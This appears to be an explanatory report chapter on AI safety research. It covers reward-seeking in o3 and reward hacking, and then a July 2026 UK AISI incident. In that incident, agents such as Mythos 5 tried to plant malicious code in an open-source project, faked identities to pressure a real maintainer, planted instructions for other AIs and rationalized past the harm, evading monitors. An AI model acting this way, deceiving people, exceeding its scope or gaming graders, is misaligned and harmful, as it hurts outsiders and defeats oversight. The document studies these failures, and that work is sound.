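It is an open question whether a system could be strong enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis without also being broad. Training on many kinds of task may also create a danger of its own. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand kinds of task, from fixing programs to summarizing contracts. The tasks have little in common except that an automated grader scores every one. The model could therefore learn to do all of them by figuring out what the grader rewards and supplying it.

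Researchers call this reward-seeking. OpenAI defines a reward-seeking model as one that has an internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that earns high rewards without any notion of a grader is not reward-seeking.

The most direct evidence that training can produce reward-seeking comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Late training versions had more search power than early ones and had probably moved further from the human prior. Their breadth of knowledge and autonomy probably differed little, since all started from the same base model and took the same tests, mostly in coding. Each task ended with a grade, so the training horizon was short.

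### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows that intent. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, led models to believe, falsely, that the grader's criteria conflicted with what everyone else wanted. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

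Their method has four steps:

1. *Invent two opposite worlds.* In one, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. The styles are equally good, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. *Write the evidence.* A language model turns each world into more than 9,000 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
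3. *Train two copies.* Each copy of the model trains on the documents from one world.
4. *Compare behaviour.* Both copies do the same programming tasks. If each copy mostly uses the style that its own grader supposedly prefers, the model sides with the grader.

It would have been easier to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe it or might realize it was being tested. One model noticed that a question pitted the grader against users, and it reasoned that it should choose users because graders would reward that choice.

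The documents also have to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and the results were useless. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described opposing preferences, the method correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please.

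They then applied it to versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more. Their choices between two other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, with higher stakes than the one involving quotation marks, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

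| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version also broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, which is consistent with an existing belief that graders care about finished tasks.

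### More training, more skill

This was a single run, and each later version had received more of whatever training the run included. Later versions were also more skilled, and perhaps more aware of being AI models in training. Any of these differences could explain the rise, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of task variety.

Later versions may also have been better at acting on what they read. If the early version already leaned slightly toward the grader, as the 16-point gap suggests, a later version that leaned no further but used the documents better would show a larger gap. The flat results for other pairs of parties don't fully rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership, for example, would show no gap however well it used the documents.

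How often the model reasoned openly about graders did not rise in the same way. On tests that targeted reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined did so in 30% and 32% of transcripts. In one cherry-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model noticed data showing that the grader rewarded even ones and gave an even number. Beliefs about the grader may therefore have gained influence over the model's behavior during training, even though the model mentioned graders about as often.

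vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or the model may know too little about graders, but the failure does show that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

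*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* also cites a cleaner test of the amount of training. The test compares two Olmo releases with the same base model and data, one of which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Statements that it was being tested appeared about twice as often in the longer-trained model's output. More training on the same tasks can therefore make a model more likely to recognize tests, but recognizing a test is different from choosing what the grader would reward.

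### How a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A trait here is any feature of a model's behaviour whose frequency researchers can track, such as flattering the user or reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the pressures that training puts on a trait, so that researchers can measure what they now mostly argue about in words. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several reinforcement learning setups.

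The basic idea is easiest to see in a related work, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For each possible answer, let *w* be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Let *T* be 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *T*)

The covariance of *w* and *T* is the average of *w* × *T* minus the product of their separate averages, all taken over the old probabilities. The first term is the trait's new frequency. The second term is its old frequency, because probabilities add up to 1 and so the average of *w* is 1. The covariance therefore exactly equals the change in the trait's frequency, and a trait spreads whenever the answers that have it gain probability faster than the rest.

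In the earlier example of eight answers, the two right ones get +1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58 each. Suppose both right answers and one wrong one begin by restating the question, so the share that do so starts at 37.5%. If a small training step multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 plus a tenth of its score, that share rises to about 41%, even though the opening sentence had no effect on the grade.

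*Trait Hitchhiking* uses a simulated model that chooses from a fixed list of actions to show that a trait can spread during training without affecting reward. A hidden quality determined each action's reward, while the trait had no influence on reward but could be more or less common among good actions. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no action had the trait at the start, it never appeared. The rise of reward-seeking in o3 therefore does not prove that reward-seeking earned the reward, since it may have accompanied some other skill that did.

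Some evidence suggests that thinking about graders earns reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that are not. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

### One general strategy against many special ones

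*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A toy model with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

A model can approach each task in one of three ways. A plain attempt always fails. Each kind of task has its own special technique, which works only on that kind. A general strategy, working out what the grader checks, succeeds on every kind. At the start of training, for every 100,000 plain attempts at a task, the model makes 1,000 with the right special technique and one with the general strategy.

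Training lasts 20 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task. Each round doubles the weight of whatever succeeds in it. A special technique gains weight only in rounds on its own kind of task, while the general strategy gains weight in every round.

| Kinds of task | Doublings for each special technique | Doublings for the general strategy | Final share of attempts that use the general strategy |
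|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 48% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 89% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 91% |

Training on varied tasks favors the general strategy, even though it never succeeds more often than the special technique does on that technique's own task. Every task provides practice in the general strategy, while each special technique is practiced only on its own kind of task, which comes up less often as variety increases.

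The amount of training also matters, but only when the tasks vary. Over *R* rounds with *N* kinds of task, the general strategy doubles *R* × (1 − 1/*N*) more times than each special technique. With one kind of task the difference is zero, so the special technique would still be a thousand times as common after a million rounds. With four kinds, the general strategy makes up only 0.2% of attempts after 8 rounds, but 89% after 20.

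All of this assumes that what the model learns about one grader carries over fully to the others. With four kinds of task, if only a third of the benefit carried over, the general strategy would get 10 doublings instead of 20, and its final share would be under 1%. How much carries over between real tasks is an empirical question.

*Physics of RL* uses a more developed toy model, in which enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between where it does and doesn't become dominant is roughly a straight line when initial probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales. But in the 20-round example, 20 doublings multiply the general strategy's weight by only about a million, so if it starts out much rarer than one in a million, no amount of variety will make it common. We can therefore use toy models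 to show that variety *could* matter, but not to determine how much is too much.

The o3 results fit the hypothesis that variety favours reward-seeking, but they don't test it. A direct test would train some copies of a model on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand, using the same amount of compute for each copy. It would then give all of them the contrasting beliefs. The copies would need to be about equally skilled, because skill could increase the gap by itself.

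### Honest work is a general strategy too

The general strategy in the numerical example could also be a good one. Understanding what the user wants and doing it well works on every kind of task, so variety should favour that too. Variety even helps against some kinds of misplaced goal. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. If the coin had been elsewhere in some training levels, running right would have failed in those levels.

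They doubt that variety can remove reward-seeking in the same way, because a reward-seeker adapts to every new grader. Training favours reward-seeking over honest work when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, and otherwise favours neither. Suppose honest work starts out a thousand times as common as reward-seeking, and both succeed whenever the grader is sound. If 5% of the graders reward something the user doesn't want, 200 rounds of training include 10 in which only reward-seeking succeeds. If each of those rounds doubles reward-seeking relative to honest work, ten are just enough to cancel the thousandfold lead. If the graders were faultless, honest work would keep its lead however long training lasted.

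The danger in this example depends on the number of rounds with a faulty grader, so it grows with both the total amount of training and the share of faulty graders. Gao and colleagues studied optimization against one fixed grader, where the harm was bad answers. With many graders, the model may also learn a lasting tendency to seek high scores, which it can then apply to a grader it wasn't trained on.

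Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour, and that it has no special advantage over the others. It adds that training is far from certain to produce any of these motives, partly because developers can change which ones earn the most reward.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests a program is supposed to pass. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Højmark and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that models trained on open reward hacking also behave worse on prompts very different from the training tasks. In similar experiments, training models on a narrow misdeed, such as writing insecure code, has led to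 harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research.

The method of contrasting beliefs also detects this spread. Højmark and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and to a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. Rewarding the model for one way of cheating made it more responsive to graders in general. This is stronger evidence about cause than the o3 series, because the two versions share a starting point and differ by a known piece of training.

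*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also found wider misalignment after reward hacking in open models, though the amount depended on the setup. One of the most misaligned models was a version of Olmo with only 7 billion parameters, which had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. When the researchers used prompts instead, they found more extreme examples of bad behaviour, but some of the runs with documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment.

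One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers say in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. If the model then cheats, it is following its instructions, so rewarding it no longer trains it to go against what its developers asked for. In the example with 200 rounds, this would turn some of the 10 rounds that favour reward-seeking into rounds that both strategies can win. Several groups have studied this remedy, including MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to Højmark and colleagues, it only partially reduces the problem and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

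### Training on good behaviour

If a bad habit learned on one kind of task can spread to others, a good one might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In one, a user can't find a study of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the model cited earlier, and a good answer must clearly withdraw the claim.

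One model trained on data that was 95% ordinary material and 5% these conversations, and another trained on ordinary material alone with the same amount of computing. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its results were statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

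In a second experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. On impossible programming tasks, which encourage cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. So special training in a single domain can improve behaviour in many others, just as training on insecure code can cause misbehaviour outside coding.

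A third experiment kept the 5% of conversations from all 12 domains but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the 15 traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on 7. Both models trained on equally varied conversations, so the difference in how they generalized came from what the grader rewarded.

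Reward-seeking might also explain these results, because a model that had learned to predict what graders reward could do well on honesty tests, most of which reward honest answers. The impossible programming tasks provide some evidence against this explanation, since a model that aimed only to pass the visible tests would cheat. But a more sophisticated reward-seeker might avoid cheating in case a second, hidden grader was checking for it. Højmark and colleagues' method could help by testing whether the better-behaved model stays honest when it believes that graders reward dishonesty.

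Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the work with open models and data, since OpenAI had not released its own. The main results held for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, after only 100 training steps. The effects were much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, or that the models had less room to improve.

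Good behaviour is also less of a single trait than these broad gains might suggest. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment evaluations, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

### Three kinds of breadth

The health experiment separates breadth of training tasks from breadth of knowledge. The special training was narrow, but it also affected deception and programming. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that personas explain this. A model that has read much of human writing has learned what careful and careless people are like across many fields. Rewarding careful medical advice may strengthen a careful character, which then affects how the model writes code. On this account, broad knowledge lets a good or bad habit spread. A chess program has no such wider character,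 so a dubious trick it was rewarded for would not spread this way.

If the numerical example is roughly right, the variety of training tasks determines whether the model learns many separate techniques or one general approach. The quality of the graders then influences which general approach it learns.

Whether variety alone produces dangerous motives matters for the tradeoff argument, because transformative work such as speeding up science probably needs a model that can handle many kinds of task. If it did, the training that makes a model useful would also make it unsafe. The evidence so far points more to variety combined with faulty graders as the cause, and developers can improve graders without giving up variety. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, changing what 5% of the training rewarded was enough to improve behaviour broadly, without impairing the model's ability to follow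 instructions. However, better graders are hard to build for tasks whose results people can't easily judge, which include much of the most valuable research.

Developers can also narrow the third kind of breadth, the range of actions a model is permitted to take. A reward-seeking model that is allowed to edit files in only one folder can spoil a program or fake a test result. The same model with access to email, payments and other people's software could mislead strangers or interfere with the systems that grade it. Limiting its permissions reduces the damage it can do but doesn't remove its motive, so the limits would have to hold every time the model saw a way to score better by getting around them.

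## The UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026: autonomy

In July 2026, AI agents with very loose limits on their actions acted against people outside the test they were taking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked them to find a piece of protected data, the "flag", in a simulated computer network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

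AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* describes the most serious case. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly and hid instructions where they expected other AI systems to read them. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

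The agents had a lot of autonomy, because they worked on the live internet for many steps without anyone approving what they did. They had considerable search power and broad knowledge. They were also permitted a wide range of actions, since nobody had told them which uses of the internet were off limits. The runs were long, but nothing suggests that the agents' concerns extended beyond getting the flag. Their distance from the human prior is unknown.

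### Ten runs out of 122

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Runs are a better measure than actions, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35, so Mythos 5's rate was about seven times Sol's. If the ten cases had fallen at random among the 78 runs, Sol would have had at most one of them less than 2% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. The rates are still imprecise. The results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and from almost zero to 15% for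 Sol. The lack of cases among the other five models is weak evidence that they behave well, because they averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of five would get through nine runs without a case 13% of the time.

Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they depend on the runs being independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. If some of Mythos 5's nine runs resulted from another, they are weaker evidence than nine separate cases would be. According to the security firm Red Sky Alliance, AISI itself cautioned that the 19 actions are a count, not a rate.

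### Permission, means and disposition

People use "autonomy" for three properties of AI agents: permission, means and disposition. Permission is what an agent may do unsupervised, means are the tools and connections it can act through, and disposition is its tendency to exceed its remit. For example, a house-sitter may have permission to stay for a week without phoning the owners, and a key that also opens the study where they keep their letters. Whether she reads the letters also depends on her character. Autonomy as defined earlier covers permission and means but not disposition.

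The models in AISI's exercise had broadly the same permission and means, yet they behaved differently. The difference must therefore come from their dispositions or from how well they could use those means.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, so the instructions did not protect those organizations. In one case, according to Red Sky Alliance, malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems within an hour.

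Without internet access, an agent with the same disposition could not have reached anyone outside AISI. When the institute later replayed the incident with simulated responses and no connection, Mythos 5 was at least as aggressive, but no real person was at risk. Cutting the connection works only if the agent cannot break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates it from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out in the July exercise, but Red Sky Alliance mentions that a similar OpenAI incident days earlier involved a previously unknown software flaw. A system with enough search power may be able to find means that its operators did not intend to give it.

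### What contributed to it

AISI lists several contributing causes, and they correspond to different quantities.

The agent persisted when its first attempts failed, and some of the routes it found involved deceiving people. Run length and search power both matter here, because a longer run allows more attempts and a weaker system would have found fewer routes. But a persistent agent could have kept to permitted routes, so neither quantity explains why this one went beyond them.

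*Hard or misconfigured tasks.* In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent wrongly believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. Task difficulty is not one of the five quantities, but it affects what a search finds. Suppose an agent tries routes in random order, whether or not they are permitted, until one works. Two of the routes are forbidden because they go through people unconnected to the task. If nine permitted routes would work, the agent tries a forbidden one before succeeding 18% of the time. For the same agent, the figure rises to 67% if only one permitted route would work, and to 100% if none would.

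This fits Bensinger's view that danger depends on how hard a goal is to reach. But AISI says that in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

One cause was that AISI did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people. It had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. This cause concerns breadth, since AISI left the range of permitted actions undefined. The disabled filters also concern breadth, because such filters normally narrow what a model can do in cybersecurity. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical report lists the disabled filters among five possible factors.

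Open internet access and weak monitoring are both matters of autonomy. The out-of-scope activity occurred between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed it when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so live monitoring of the evaluation could have cut the agents' unsupervised time from days to perhaps an hour.

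The most effective safeguard came from outside. According to Red Sky Alliance, the maintainer had a chance to catch the malicious code only because GitHub, which hosts the project, does not run automatic checks on a newcomer's contribution until a maintainer approves them. The person who approved or refused the decisive step was the intended victim, not the operator.

### Replaying the incident

In October AISI published a second investigation, into why the model behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from the point where it was about to submit the malicious code and used another AI system to simulate the internet.

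They could do this because a long run eventually produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary by replacing wording that described real people as characters in the exercise, and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person, that the account was older than the exercise and that an attack would not lead to the flag. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

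Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers asked it about the situation separately, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the summary, but it still continued the attack.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the summary also included a section ordering it not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still a high rate for breaking a direct order, although operators normally put such rules in their own instructions rather than in a summary, and the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps. The replays also start with an agent about to carry out an attack it has already planned, so they don't show how often an agent starting from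 scratch would get that far.

All the other models in the main comparison except Opus 5.5 also attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Reasons that point one way

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during the original run, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, but many human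 programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the target could not be a stranger because a proper test would never require an attack on one. This argument assumes that the test required the attack.

All these bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability can't explain them. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, even though the evidence was mostly against it. The researchers had another model judge what the agent had observed in 25 runs. It found that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and supported a link in one.

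Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. Their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Their hypothesis resembles the reward-seeking one, but a model could reason this way without any notion of a grader.

The bias also makes it harder to limit autonomy through monitoring. In one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that a monitor it runs on finished transcripts would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. AISI's alert avoided this weakness because it depended on where data was going rather than on the agent's account of its actions.

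### A hundred other scenarios

AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They ran each challenge two to five times per model.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going through with it |
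|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This is much better evidence that Mythos 5 and Sol differ than the original 122 runs were. The ratio between their rates is similar, at almost nine to one, but both rates are two to three times as high as in July. The rate evidently depends on the situation as well as the model, so neither 21% nor 60% is a fixed property of Mythos 5.

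Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted an attack, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected an attack to be impractical. A more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors. A more capable system can do more with the same internet connection, so autonomy can rise with search power even when the operator changes nothing.

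### Better training or a better eye for tests

The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they suspected a test.

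Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that AISI published its investigation. The assessment confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic regards the model's behaviour as severe. The case for training comes mainly from Anthropic's earlier study of its own four incidents, in which it found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models over time, with Mythos 5 an outlier. Anthropic tentatively attributes the decline to changes in its training, but it could not identify a single root cause of the bias.

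AISI is cautious because the newer models also recognized the tests much more often. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, one that checks its conduct, in only 2% of runs. After reading the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain why Opus 5.5 behaved so well, and they say they can't confidently attribute its behavior to better alignment.

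A model that suspects an alignment test has a reason to behave well, so its results may look too good. If it instead suspects a simulation in which nobody outside is real, it has less reason to hold back, and its results may look too bad. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it still attempted an attack in 32%. That conduct broke its instructions whatever it believed, but it may not predict what Astra would do to people it believed to be real.

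Test awareness alone could explain Mythos 5.1's low attack rate only if the model suspected an alignment test in nearly every run. If it had the same disposition as Mythos 5, which attacked in 60% of runs, but never attacked when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect one in 99.5% of runs to bring the rate down to 0.3%. If it had failed to suspect a test in one run in ten, we would expect about 18 attacks in its 300 runs, but there was only one. That level of suspicion is possible, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down. However, being able to recognize a test does not guarantee good behaviour, since Mythos 5 identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of cases when asked afterward.

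Training could also have produced both changes. If developers reward a model for restraint in staged temptations, it may learn restraint, learn to recognize the staging, or both. Researchers could tell these apart by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with the representation of the grader, and then repeating the scenarios. If attacks stayed rare, the model would have learned restraint.

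### What the internet access was for

AISI gave the agents so much freedom because it wanted to measure the most a model could do, and a capable human attacker can use the internet. The agents also needed to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

These reasons concern different freedoms. An agent can solve a long challenge only if it can take many steps inside the simulated network without waiting for approval, and being able to download tools also helps. Neither requires opening accounts or writing to strangers. In the July runs, the freedom to do those things made the worst actions possible without helping with the task. The maintainer had no connection to the network that held the flag, so even a successful attack would not have brought the agent closer to it.

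An operator can therefore remove much of the danger while keeping most of the capability by letting the agent work freely inside the network and requiring approval for anything that changes something outside it. AISI has moved in this direction and now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. It paused its riskiest evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations.

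The restrictions make the test safer, but they also make its results a less certain guide to how the model would behave with real access. Real attackers deceive people, so a test without any people to deceive may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. AISI can simulate the people, as it did in the replays, but GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model may recognize that they are simulated.

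The same division is harder to make for work meant to change something in the outside world. An agent that runs a laboratory or negotiates with suppliers has to contact strangers and spend money, so blocking every outside action would also stop the work. Its operators could require approval for the actions that matter most, but they would have to know which ones those are. Mythos 5's explanations would have been a poor guide, since they consistently described a real person as part of the exercise.

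## Training for short-term approval: time horizon

An AI agent that runs for days has more chances to do harm than one that stops after an hour, as AISI's July tests suggest. But run length is only one of the four senses of time horizon, and a system's horizon can be long in one sense and short in another. For example, a model might take 20 minutes to write a program that would take a person a week. Its goals might extend years ahead even if training rewarded each action only for its immediate results (a short training horizon).

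In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published MONA, a training method that shortens only the training horizon. A system trained this way can still work for as long as before, on equally long tasks, with the same breadth and autonomy. Training still searches for the best next action, but no longer for plans that pay off several steps later, which reduces search power somewhat. The method doesn't limit distance from the human prior. Its effect on the span of concern is uncertain, because a model rewarded only for short-term results may still have long-term aims.

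### How long a task would take a person

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. *Time people.* Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings.
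2. *Run the model.* The model attempts each task six times.
3. *Fit a curve.* An S-shaped logistic curve predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task length doubles. If the factor is 2 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model has a one-in-three chance of completing an 80-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task. Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

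METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

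By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too short to measure the leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used a set of tasks that included much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year.

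The update also tested judgment, with much worse results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. A horizon of a week therefore applies to well-specified tasks with a clear test of success, done by someone new to the project, rather than to a typical week in an office.

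The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human task times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. Equal multiples of the time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

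### Rewards that stop at the next step

When an ordinary reinforcement learning task has several steps, each action earns credit for the rewards that come later. A model can therefore learn to make an early move that has no value of its own but makes a later reward easier to get. That is how planning develops, but it also lets a model learn to corrupt the measurement that will determine its later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what training maximizes at each step *i*:

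- ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ (often with less weight on later rewards)
- MONA: *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

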